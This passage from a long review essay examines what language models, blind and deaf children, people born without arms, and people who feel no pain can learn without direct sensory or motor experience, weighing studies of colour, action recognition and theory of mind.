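Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in two versions of Google's Gemma 3 whose activity correlated with people's ratings, in most cases at 0.6 to 0.8. When they amplified a feature linked to social meaning, the model listed more social properties. This supports the idea that models have the information but don't use it, though the researchers treat the evidence as exploratory because both models come from the same family.

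Some of the gap may come from how companies train models to behave as assistants. A small Qwen model scored 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised its score from 0.27 to 0.34, whereas telling it to recall its own experiences lowered the score to 0.21. The gap remained large in every case. A low score doesn't mean that a model lacks the concept of justice, since a lawyer might also think of courts before feelings.

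In a very different experiment, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) also found that models were weak on feelings. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, they recorded the brain activity of a Mandarin storyteller and 22 listeners. They then used people's and five models' ratings of 766 words from the stories to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. The models' ratings differed most from people's on emotion, social meaning and whether something is alive, and less on perception and movement. This fits poorly with the results of Xu and colleagues, whose models did best on whether a word is good or bad. A model may rate words' pleasantness accurately and still miss much of how emotion is connected with everything else. So models' strengths and weaknesses don't simply divide into thought and the senses.

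### The colour of mathematics

If a model's answers about colour differ from people's, the cause could be that it has never seen colour or that it is unlike a person in many other ways. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical or Embodied?*, tried to separate these explanations by including people with limited colour vision. They compared more than 500 men with typical colour vision, more than 150 colour-blind men, a group of painters, and GPT-3.5. Most colour-blind people see some colours but confuse others.

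Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* describes a study that asked people and GPT-3.5 which of a dozen colours best fitted various words. Some, like "blood", have an obvious colour. Others were emotions, academic subjects, numbers or invented words. Typically, 20% to 40% of people chose the same colour for a word, when chance would give about 8%. People associated mathematics with blue, and GPT-3.5 did so even more strongly. But for the invented word "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. When asked for the opposite colour to mathematics, people most often said pink and the model said purple.

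The colour-blind men's answers were closer to those of the men with typical vision than to the model's. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people relied only on statistics in language, their answers should resemble the model's. He thinks they also draw on their emotions, their experience of sound, and whatever colours or shades of grey they can see.

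That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. Colour-blind men share much with other men besides partial colour vision, including childhoods in which people corrected their mistakes. People blind from birth would have been a better test, since they have bodies and emotions but no colour vision. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025 and had matched people's colour structure far less well than GPT-4, so its weaknesses may be poor evidence of what text can teach.

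The painters were the most likely to cite physical experience when explaining their choices. The researchers take this as evidence that handling colour deepens people's understanding of it. But painters also read and talk about colour more than most people, so language could explain some of the difference. USC Chan reports that ChatGPT handled the phrase "very pink party" better than "burgundy meeting", as one would expect if it relies on phrases in its training text.

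### Instructions for a robot

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) compared language models with a system that learned words by acting. The system controlled a simulated robot in a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The robot could turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. The system began with no information about word meanings and learned by imitating 10,000 demonstrations of instructions such as "go to the red ball".

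For each of the 108 instructions, the researchers then compared the 15 nearest neighbours in the robot's system with those in other models. Three language models that learn by predicting the next word (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) shared about 70% of these neighbours with the robot's system, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The language models shared 83% to 93% with one another. Milano and Nolfi conclude that learning from text and learning from action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

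The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the instructions overlap so much. The researchers built them from six phrases, six colours and three objects, so "go to the red ball" and "go to the blue ball" share most of their words. Two systems could agree about which instructions are neighbours largely by registering shared words, and comparing them with random vectors doesn't rule this out. When Milano and Nolfi looked only at each instruction's nearest neighbour, the robot's system and the language models agreed about 5% of the time. That is well above chance, but it suggests that the systems share broad groupings more than fine distinctions. The result also doesn't conflict with the models' poor ratings of bodily movement, because a simulated robot with six moves has no muscles or sense of effort.

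### What images add

If training on text leaves gaps in a model's sensory information, training on images should fill some of them. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, classing GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images and the other two as text-only. They used people's ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 qualities is related to vision. The score was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine something and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities closest to vision. Closeness to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

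But GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at almost everything, and Xu and colleagues admit they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may therefore not be needed to explain GPT-4's advantage.

A fairer comparison is between a language model and a version of the same model with vision added. Yang and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sensory experience, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Across four pairs of models, adding vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, the best models scored 92% and human volunteers scored 88%. On visual questions, people scored 85%, while the best model, the text-only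 Qwen-Max, scored 61%.

Many of the hardest visual questions required mentally moving shapes. For example, if someone cuts a 3 in half horizontally, which way does the opening of the bottom half face? Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up", but the answer is "left". Newer models would probably score higher, since the models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, but the small difference within each pair would still need explaining. Yang and colleagues blame the training data, which mostly pair still pictures with captions and teach little about how things look when they turn or fold.

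The timing of image training may also matter. In another of their tests, a model had to represent a sensory word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. CLIP, which learns from the start by matching pictures to captions, scored highest on visual words, at 75%. Most of the other vision models were already trained as language models before images were added.

An image in the question can also help a model, apart from anything it learned in training. Mukherjee and colleagues asked people and models how strongly they associated 71 colours with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". A small text-only Qwen model, which received the colours as hex codes, correlated with people at about 0.4. Its counterpart with vision, which could also receive a patch of the colour, reached 0.5. But in the grounding-gap study, where the tasks included no pictures, the vision versions of similar Qwen models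 did no better than the text-only versions at listing properties, and did worse at rating words. The vision models seem to have gained more from seeing the colour patch than from the pictures in their training.

Words can replace much of the information in a picture if someone who has seen it chooses them. Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, asked GPT-4 with vision to sort photographs into 86 categories, and it got 90% right. GPT-4 without vision got 70% right from the tags photographers had added when they posted the pictures online, with the category name removed. It needed its general knowledge for this. When the researchers replaced the category names with invented words and gave it a few examples of each, its accuracy fell to 37%.

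### Whether GPT-4 counts as text-only

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as a text-only model. Xu and colleagues treat it as a model trained on text and images. Hauptman and colleagues treat it as text-only when comparing it with blind people on the colours of manufactured objects. Mukherjee and colleagues call it multimodal in their summary but "language-only" in one of their experiments. Chen and colleagues class it as a language model because the version they used accepts only text, but they add that it may also have been trained on images.

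OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4's training for outsiders to determine whether it learned from images, and the answer changes what its results mean. If it did, its 91.4% match with people's colour structure and its results with hex codes would be little evidence of how much text can teach. Any lower bound on the perceptual information in language, of the kind Marjieh and colleagues proposed, would then have to rest on other models. If GPT-4 learned only from text, those results are strong evidence of what language can teach, but its improvement over GPT-3.5 on visual qualities can't be due to images.

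Models known to have learned only from text are safer evidence of what text can teach about the senses. Qwen3's response to being told to see and DeepSeek-V3's ratings of words show that text contains a lot of sensory information. However, developers often train these models further on human feedback, so even their results may partly reflect the judgments of people who can see.

The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, and Chlapanis and colleagues note that these models have no text-only counterparts for comparison. Text-only models are now mainly research tools for finding out what a model can learn from language alone.

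## Learning about other minds without sight, and without early language

Sighted babies learn a lot about other people's minds by watching. They can't see a belief, but before they can follow a conversation, they can see which toy someone is looking at, whether she smiles or frowns at it, and what she reaches for. A learner without sight has to learn about minds without these visual cues.

Much of the research concerns joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Sighted babies do this largely by exchanging glances. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* (Molinaro, Micheletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of children aged 28 to 40 months. Fewer than a third of those with almost no sight could share their interest in a toy or an event, compared with more than 80% of sighted children and of children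 with a little more vision. A blind baby may also turn its head away from a parent, who takes this for a lack of interest and responds less, which can make joint attention even harder.

Parents of blind infants can learn to share attention through touch and voice instead of sight. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026), they often need to be more explicit about their feelings and intentions, and doing so may partly make up for what the child can't see.

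Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, add that a child's own experience of seeing may matter. For example, a child who looks in a mirror and finds a stain on her shirt learns how looking leads to knowing, and may then understand when someone else makes the same discovery.

Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, found that these children understood beliefs no worse than other children did. This suggests that exchanging glances with a parent isn't essential to learning to understand beliefs. Glances may still help, since these children could exchange them with other people.

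### Testing beliefs by touch and sound

In a false-belief task, participants predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do or think. In the best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. Sally comes back for her marble, and the child has to say where she will look. Younger children often choose the box, where the marble is. Most sighted children begin to pass between the ages of three and five.

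Another version uses a container with the wrong thing inside, such as a sweet tube full of pencils. The child discovers the pencils and then has to say what a friend would expect to find. This is a poor test for blind children, who can't see the label on the tube, so researchers use containers that a child can recognise by touch, such as an egg carton full of bouncy balls. Brambring and Asbrock also used sound, playing children a familiar song, pausing it, and then playing a different ending. The children had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear.

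Good studies also include control questions, such as where the marble is now and where it was at the start. A child who gets these wrong may have lost track of the story, so a wrong answer about Sally is weak evidence about the child's grasp of belief.

In the harder, second-order tasks, participants have to work out what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. For example, a boy moves some chocolate without realising that his sister is watching through the window, and participants have to say where the boy thinks she will look for it.

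### Catching up by eleven

In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of task to Chinese children who had been visually impaired since age three or earlier. They left out children whose blindness came from premature birth, a brain injury or a brain tumour, and those with autism or other disabilities, because these can affect theory of mind directly. For one task, they hid sunflower seeds in a thermos cup, an object that blind and sighted children both knew well.

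The researchers tested 117 visually impaired children aged 7 to 14 and 124 sighted children aged 3 to 10. All the sighted children aged 8 or older got full marks on both kinds of task, as did all the visually impaired children aged 11 or older, so the main analysis covered ages 7 to 10. "Totally blind" children had at most minimal light perception, while "legally blind" children could see more, but still very poorly. The last row of the table gives the scores of the sighted six-year-olds, who were not part of the main comparison.

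| Group | Number of children | Average vocabulary score | First-order score (out of 4) | Second-order score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, 7 to 10 | 60 | 51 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Legally blind, 7 to 10 | 33 | 34 | 3.85 | 3.09 |
| Totally blind, 7 to 10 | 23 | 34 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
| Sighted, 6 | 18 | 32 | 4.00 | 2.61 |

Yang and colleagues measured verbal ability by asking children to explain words, and found that it moderated the gap, meaning that the size of the gap depended on it. Let $v$ be a child's vocabulary, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole sample. For first-order tasks, their model puts the difference between totally blind and sighted children at

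$$-0.61+1.22v,$$

also in standard deviations. Totally blind children with small vocabularies ($v=-1$) were 1.83 behind. For those with large vocabularies ($v=1$), there was no reliable difference. The pattern was similar for second-order tasks, where legally blind children were also behind if their vocabularies were small.

This is weaker evidence that language makes up for missing sight than it appears. Every sighted child aged 7 to 10 got full marks on the first-order tasks, so their scores couldn't rise with vocabulary. The formula therefore shows little more than that blind children who knew more words did better. The groups' vocabularies also barely overlapped. A vocabulary score one standard deviation below average was about 31, and sighted children of these ages averaged 51, so there were almost no sighted children to compare with the blind children who did worst.

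The sighted six-year-olds knew about as many words as the totally blind children and did only slightly better on the second-order tasks, so a smaller vocabulary could explain most of why the blind children lagged on those tasks. But something besides vocabulary seems to have held the totally blind children back on the first-order tasks, because the six-year-olds got full marks and they did not, despite being more than two years older on average.

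These tasks become too easy at about age 11, so Yang and colleagues used a harder one in their second study, which had 166 visually impaired participants aged 7 to 19. The task uses stories in which someone commits a faux pas, such as criticising a toy aeroplane without realising that the listener gave it as a present. To explain what went wrong, participants must keep track of what the speaker didn't know and how the listener felt.

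Older participants and those with larger vocabularies did better. In an analysis that included age, vocabulary and remaining sight, vocabulary was the strongest predictor (standardised coefficient 0.52), followed by age (0.36). Remaining sight had no reliable effect. Few participants could see much, and none was fully sighted, so the study couldn't show whether normal sight would have helped. But it suggests that among young people with very poor vision, seeing slightly more makes little difference once they have had years to talk with others.

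### Why some studies find no delay

Most earlier studies also found that blind children pass false-belief tasks later than sighted children, but they disagreed about how much later. Brambring and Asbrock used adapted tasks and found one of the smaller delays. Sighted children passed reliably at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7.

Pijnacker, Vervloed and Steenbergen (2012), in *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, found no delay. They compared 24 visually impaired Dutch children aged 6 to 13 with 24 sighted children of similar age and verbal intelligence. The two groups did equally well on stories about beliefs and on stories with jokes, white lies, sarcasm and other remarks not meant literally.

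One reason for the different result is that most of Pijnacker and colleagues' participants could see something. Only three of the 24 were totally blind, according to Yang and colleagues, whose own legally blind participants did nearly as well as sighted children on first-order tasks. A group made up mostly of such children might therefore show no delay. Many of the Dutch children were also old enough to have caught up. With only 24 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

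Pijnacker and colleagues suspect that the tests cause some of the delay. In their study, all the sighted children got full marks on the tasks with objects in containers, but five of the visually impaired children did not, even though they could identify the objects by touch. Many studies that found delays had used tasks like these. Stories may have the opposite bias, because blind people often remember what they hear better. However, Yang and colleagues used stories in their second-order tasks and still found a delay.

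The cause of blindness also matters. A condition that damages the eyes may also damage the brain, which could delay a child's understanding of beliefs whether or not the child can see. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe a study by Begeer and colleagues that found delays in children whose blindness had a neural cause but not in those whose problem was confined to the eyeball. Yang and colleagues' exclusions make brain damage a less likely explanation for their result, but they didn't separate their participants by cause of blindness.

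Richardson and colleagues wrote stories that blind children could follow without pictures. Twelve blind children aged 4 to 11 answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for 21 sighted children. The difference was no longer statistically reliable when the analysis included three more sighted children who were slightly too old or too young for the main comparison. The blind children were not reliably worse on questions about false beliefs or about what a character could see.

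Together, the studies suggest that totally blind children are often delayed by a year or more on false-belief tasks, but that the delay is temporary. They don't show how much of the delay comes from the lack of sight.

### How blind adults think about seeing

By adulthood, blind and sighted people do about equally well on theory-of-mind tasks. That leaves open whether they think about minds in the same way, and how blind people understand experiences they have never had. One theory is that people understand others by simulation, imagining themselves in the other person's place and drawing on similar experiences of their own. Another is that they use an intuitive theory of how seeing, believing and wanting are connected. A person born blind has no experience of seeing to draw on, but could learn a theory of it from what other people say and do.

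Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned blind and sighted adults as they listened to stories about people's thoughts. The same brain regions responded in both groups, and equally strongly whether a character learned something by seeing or by hearing. MIT News reports that it remained unclear whether genes fix this organisation or it depends on experience such as language.

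A brain region could respond equally to two kinds of story even if separate groups of cells within it responded to each. In *Thinking about seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) therefore reanalysed the scans of 13 of the sighted adults and nine who were born blind. In some stories, a character recognised a friend's handwriting or saw a worried face. In others, the character recognised footsteps or heard a worried voice.

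The researchers divided each person's data into two halves and compared the pattern of activity across a region. If the region distinguishes seeing from hearing, the pattern for seeing stories in one half should resemble the pattern for seeing stories in the other half more than it resembles the pattern for hearing stories. They measured this as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z_{SS}+z_{HH})-z_{SH},$$

where $z_{SS}$ is the correlation between the two halves for seeing stories, $z_{HH}$ is the same for hearing stories, and $z_{SH}$ is the correlation between seeing and hearing stories. The researchers first rescaled the correlations so that they could compare them fairly.

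The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, made the distinction in both blind and sighted people. On the rescaled measure, patterns for the same kind of story correlated at 1.1 in both groups, while patterns for different kinds correlated at 0.93 in blind people and 0.95 in sighted people. None of the theory-of-mind regions distinguished stories that ended well for the character from stories that ended badly.

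The effect is small, and only eight of the blind volunteers provided data for this region. The region might also have responded to differences in what the stories described, such as handwriting in some and footsteps in others. But a search of the whole brain, with both groups combined, found no other region that made the distinction. If the wording of the stories were responsible, one would expect areas that process language to make it too.

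The result counts against the idea that people must re-create an experience of seeing to understand it in others. Blind people could still simulate learning something by touch or sound, but it is unclear why that would produce a separate pattern for seeing.

Richardson and colleagues scanned 17 blind children and teenagers with a similar method and found much the same pattern as in 114 sighted ones, but weaker. They conclude that vision helps theory of mind develop but is not necessary for it.

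Blind adults can still be at a disadvantage in a particular conversation. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) compared 19 blind Polish adults, who listened to 12 short dialogues, with 20 sighted adults, who watched films of them. In one dialogue, a woman tells a man that she has two tickets for "Don Giovanni", and he asks who Don Giovanni is fighting. Participants had to recognise that she was inviting him to the opera. The blind adults answered 51% of the questions correctly, and the sighted adults 62%. Sak-Wernicka attributes the difference to missing information rather than to a poorer understanding of minds. The study did not include a group of sighted people who only heard the dialogues, which would have tested that explanation directly.

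### Deaf children who meet language late

Deaf children of hearing parents are in nearly the opposite position to blind children. They can see where people look, how they react and what they do, but if nobody at home signs, they may spend years without a language they can fully use.

In 1995, the psychologists Peterson and Siegal tested 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of nearly 11. Only 35% passed two versions of the task about Sally. Twenty-four of the children had hearing parents. The other two had deaf parents who signed, and they did well. Peterson and Siegal's next study, which Meristo and Surian also describe, compared children with different experiences of language.

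| Group | Average age (years; months) | Average number of tasks passed (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf, learned to sign late | 9; 4 | 1.44 |
| Deaf, with a deaf signer at home | 10; 3 | 2.73 |
| Deaf, moderate to severe hearing loss, used speech | 9; 2 | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 4; 6 | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age, but the deaf children who had grown up with a signer did not, so deafness itself can't explain the delay. Teachers' ratings of the children's current language did not differ reliably among the three deaf groups, which suggests that early access to language matters as well as later fluency. Schick and colleagues later confirmed that deaf children who learn to sign from birth do well on these tasks.

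Late signers might understand beliefs but struggle with the wording of the questions, so researchers test them with tasks that need very little language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes studies in which deaf children with delayed language still did badly on such tasks, and their vocabulary predicted how well they did.

Meristo and Surian also describe an experiment with toddlers just under two years old, who watched a cartoon cat chase a mouse. The mouse moved to a new hiding place while the cat was away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first where the cat should have expected to find the mouse, but none of the ten with hearing loss did. When the cat had seen the mouse move, the two groups did equally well. The difference is striking, but the groups were tiny, and other researchers have often failed to replicate similar experiments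 with infants.

Earlier access to language usually helps. In one study, children who received cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve) at around age one did about as well as hearing children on theory-of-mind tasks. In another, only 8% of children who received implants between the ages of two and five passed every false-belief task, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. However, results for implants vary a good deal between studies.

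Children also seem to need continued access to language to learn about other minds. In a study in Estonia and Sweden, deaf children who had signed from birth and attended schools that used sign language scored 82% on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, the same as hearing children. Children who had also signed from birth but whose schools taught mainly through speech and lip-reading scored 56%.

### A new language in Nicaragua

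Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after an expanded school brought many of them together. They began with gestures they had used at home, and within two generations of pupils those gestures developed into a full language. The first generation grew up with an early, limited form, so some reached adulthood with years of social experience but much less language than younger signers.

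Pyers and Senghas tested these adults on false-belief tasks that needed little language, and found that they did worse than younger signers. Two years later, the adults had learned more signs for mental states, and they scored higher when tested again. The delay can therefore last into adulthood, but people can still make progress if they gain more language then.

Morgan and Kegl compared 11 Nicaraguans who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language before the age of ten with 11 who had learned it later. In one of their cartoons, a boy fishing has hooked an old boot, and the viewer has to point to a picture of what the boy thinks he has caught. Ten of the early learners passed, compared with four of the late learners. When retelling a film, the late learners mentioned characters' mental states but often left out deception and ignorance.

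In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) studied deaf adults who had never learned a shared sign language and communicated through gestures they had developed at home. These adults had watched people interact all their lives, but this had not been enough for them to understand false beliefs.

### What talk adds to watching

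A mistaken belief is hard to recognise just by watching. Suppose a man opens a cupboard, frowns and closes it again. He might have expected to find sugar there, or he might have been checking whether he needed to buy some. If he mutters "I thought the sugar was in here", he has stated his belief, and a child who can see the sugar on the table knows it is false. Conversation has many such examples, including arguments, excuses and corrections.

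The grammar of these sentences may also help. "Anna thinks that the umbrella is in the hall" can be true even when the umbrella is in the car. A child who understands this has learned to keep a person's belief separate from the facts, as false-belief tasks require. In the studies of deaf children with limited language, both vocabulary and understanding of such sentences predicted success on these tasks. Training deaf children to use such sentences has also improved their false-belief scores.

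But grammar may not be the only way to learn that beliefs can be false. In a study of 43 deaf children, Wellman and Peterson spent six weeks teaching some of them about beliefs, using pictures of people with thought bubbles. These children's average score on false-belief tasks rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while children in the comparison groups hardly improved. Any clear way of showing that a thought can differ from reality might have helped them.

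Language seems to matter more for learning about beliefs than for reasoning about them afterwards. Xie and Alanwar note that people who lose most of their language to brain damage can still reason about other minds. Late signers' difficulties are also narrower than their test scores suggest. Many have normal friendships, and one study found that they could explain well why someone acted on a mistaken belief, even when they failed the standard tasks.

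The blind and deaf groups took different tests, so the sizes of their delays aren't directly comparable. But totally blind children in Yang and colleagues' study had caught up by age 11, while some deaf people without a full language had still not caught up as adults. This suggests that language can make up for missing sight better than watching people can for missing language.

However, both groups differ from other people in more ways than lacking sight or early language. Blind children can still hear a sigh or a hesitant voice, and feel when someone takes an object from them. Some also have smaller vocabularies than sighted children, so blindness may delay their understanding of beliefs partly by delaying their language. Deaf children without early language miss stories, shared jokes and conversations they might have overheard, any of which could matter more than vocabulary or grammar.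 Meristo and Surian add that no study has separated the effects of these children's experience from the effects of whatever caused their deafness. Children in both groups have also had mistaken beliefs and felt surprise when they found out, so neither group can show what a learner would understand about belief from words alone.

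## Understanding actions one cannot perform and pain one has never felt

Simulation theory, in its fuller form, holds that people understand an action or feeling by re-running it in their own motor or emotional system. Blind adults' understanding of sight counts against this theory, but its supporters have relied mostly on evidence about movement and pain, with which nearly everyone has plenty of experience. Researchers have also tested the theory with people born without arms and people who have never felt pain.

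### Copying an action in order to understand it

The best-known version comes from Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues, who discovered mirror neurons in macaque monkeys. These brain cells are active both when a monkey does something, such as grasping food, and when it sees someone else do the same. People might understand each other through a similar system. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes how this would happen in two steps. Suppose Anna watches a man lift a cup. Her brain would first translate his movements into the commands that would move her own arm in the same way. Because she has used those commands to drink, she would then know that he is drinking, without having to reason about it or noticing the copying. Rizzolatti and two colleagues, quoted in Tarhan, Watson and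 Buxbaum (2015), wrote that seeing an action "causes the motor system of the observer to 'resonate'".

Someone born without arms has no commands for moving a hand, because the part of the brain that would normally control it serves neighbouring parts of the body instead. She has also never learned from making hand movements what they achieve. If understanding an action requires simulating it, she should find hand actions harder to understand than other people do, but not leg actions. By the same reasoning, someone who has never felt pain should have trouble recognising it in others.

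Brain scans of typical people can't settle the matter. Their motor areas become active when they watch an action, but Pomiechowska and Csibra describe another explanation, that this activity results from interpreting the action. Anna may recognise by sight that the man is drinking, and only then think how she would do it herself, just as seeing a dog may bring the word "dog" to mind.

### Five people born without arms

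Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people whose arms had been missing or severely shortened since birth. In one of their eight experiments, volunteers watched films of an actress miming 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. They saw each film in 14 increasingly long versions, starting at a third of a second, and tried to name the action after each one. All five did as well as people with typical arms.

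Other experiments tested whether the volunteers could anticipate and remember hand actions, predict their outcomes, and infer the actor's state of mind from his movements. Despite some individual variation, the five did as well as other people. They also shared a common illusion, in which people see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, but only if a real arm could reach that position without awkwardness. Researchers had taken this as a sign that viewers consult their own motor systems, but the volunteers, who don't have typical arms, presumably learned how arms bend by watching them. Watching taught the volunteers a lot about hand actions, though it had not been enough to teach deaf adults without a shared language that beliefs can be false.

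Five people are too few to rule out a modest deficit. Vannuscorps and Caramazza later pointed out that their main statistical test, which compares one person with a group, has only about a 60% chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations. A person with a deficit that large would do worse than about 98% of typical people.

### When the evidence is poor

The 2016 study also included films that reduced an actor to 12 moving dots, one for each major joint and one for the head. With so little visual information, viewers might need to copy the movement to recognise it. Compared with typical people, three of the five volunteers did recognise fewer arm actions than leg actions, but two did slightly better on the arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from those two that sight alone could be enough to recognise actions even in these films. They changed their minds after a reanalysis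 showed that about 30% of typical people had an even larger advantage for arm actions than those two did.

They then tested three more people, one of whom had also been born without typical legs. The miming experiment again showed no deficit. With the dots, the seven people with typical legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions, such as walking backwards. The medians for 27 typical people were 14 and 17. The eighth person did worse than typical people on both kinds of action. People born without typical arms named an average of 19.9 out of 20 of the same arm actions in ordinary films, so they knew what the actions were.

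Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight and use motor simulation as a backup. Copying a movement could help someone hold it in mind for a few more seconds while working out what it is, much as people repeat a phone number under their breath. People born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures, even briefly, which supports this idea. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise letters by sight but can identify them by tracing them with a finger, and simulation might help in a similar way.

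Research on people born with facial paralysis, who can't copy a smile or the lip movements of speech, has found similar results. Carneiro (2025), in *Clarifying the contribution of motor simulation to speech perception and action recognition*, reports that they could recognise facial expressions and read lips under clear conditions. When the visual evidence was poor, recognition declined in people who couldn't simulate the movements, and in people without paralysis when something disrupted their simulation.

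Differences in visual experience, rather than a lack of motor simulation, could explain the results with dots. People with typical arms see their own arms move all day, which may make them better at recognising arm movements from dots. Testing conditions could also have affected the results, since three of the volunteers did the tests at home over a video link, but this wouldn't explain why two of them had trouble mainly with arm actions.

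### Whether something else fills in

Many of these volunteers had some use of their upper limbs. Only three of the eight lacked both arms completely, and one had fully working hands attached just below her shoulders. She could presumably have simulated using scissors, so her success with hand actions is weak evidence against the theory.

Other parts of the motor system might also compensate. When people born without hands watch a hand action, brain areas that control their mouth and legs become active. One of the volunteers writes, types and eats with his feet, so when he sees someone write, he might simulate writing with a foot. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, scanned people like him and found evidence that the brain areas that guide reaching do so whichever part of the body reaches.

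Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that this kind of simulation comes too late to explain recognition. A foot doesn't move like a hand, so the viewer has to know that the person on screen is writing before she can recall how she writes herself. This is a good argument against the theory that people understand actions by copying movements one by one, but it is less effective against a looser theory, in which the viewer first guesses the goal from what she sees and her own experience of pursuing that goal then helps her understand it.

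The viewer could also simulate what an action looks like. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that people have both done and seen most actions, and that brain areas involved in seeing movement respond more consistently to action concepts than motor areas do, even in typical people. On this view, the success of people born without arms in understanding actions they cannot perform shows only that they don't need motor simulation.

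Finally, a lifetime without arms may have made these volunteers unusually good at interpreting what they see. The case of J.R., a patient whose motor system was failing in adulthood, makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Researchers followed him for three years while a disease destroyed more and more of the areas that control movement. He found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people.

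Text-only models agreed poorly with people about how much various actions involve each part of the body, perhaps because the models had never moved. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested whether people find verbs harder to understand if they have never done the actions described. Two people born with severely shortened arms and 20 typical people decided as fast as they could whether French verbs referred to concrete or abstract actions. The two had done some of the concrete actions, such as writing, but not others, such as shovelling. Compared with typical people, they showed no detectable advantage on verbs for actions they had done over verbs for actions they had not.

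The researchers chose this task because people do it faster when they know more about a word. But knowing that shovelling is concrete takes little understanding of it. The experiment also had only two participants with atypical arms, and both had seen other people shovel, which no text-only model has done.

### Actions heard but never seen

Unlike people born without arms, people born blind can use scissors but have never seen anyone else use them. In *Do We Really Need Vision?*, Ricciardi, Bonino and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of blind and sighted people as they listened to the sounds of actions, such as cutting paper and hammering a nail, and to environmental sounds. The volunteers also mimed using objects so that the researchers could see which brain areas were active during the volunteers' own actions.

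In blind people, the sounds of actions activated a network that overlapped with the mirror system of sighted people. In both groups, this system responded more strongly to the sounds of actions participants were used to performing than to unfamiliar ones. Ricciardi and colleagues concluded that the mirror system can develop without sight, and that it represents actions in a form that doesn't depend on any one sense.

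Simulation theory predicts the stronger response to familiar actions, but the response would also occur if people first recognised the sound of hammering and then thought of how they hammer. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as other people did, which suggests that recognising an action doesn't require being able to perform it now. But they could have been drawing on memories of walking, and people born without a limb have no memories of using it.

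### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt physical pain, though they can feel touch. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied how well people with the condition understand pain in others. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), the 12 patients didn't wince or pull away when researchers pricked them, pinched them or touched them with something at 50°C.

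Patients who had never felt pain rated how painful various events would be for other people, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings did not differ from those of people who can feel pain. They were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a facial expression.

The patients watched films of accidents, such as a woman falling on a treadmill and a boxer badly twisting an ankle. The films did not show the victims' faces or let viewers hear them cry out. Compared with other people, the patients rated the accidents as less painful, varied more in their ratings, and found the films less unpleasant to watch.

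Danziger and colleagues suggest that other people's bodies respond automatically to such scenes, drawing on pain they have felt before, and that the patients have no such response to guide them. But the patients may also know less about accidents. They can learn from conversation how much it hurts to have a tooth drilled, because people often talk about it. People talk much less about how much it hurts to land on one's hip rather than one's hands, which most children learn by falling over.

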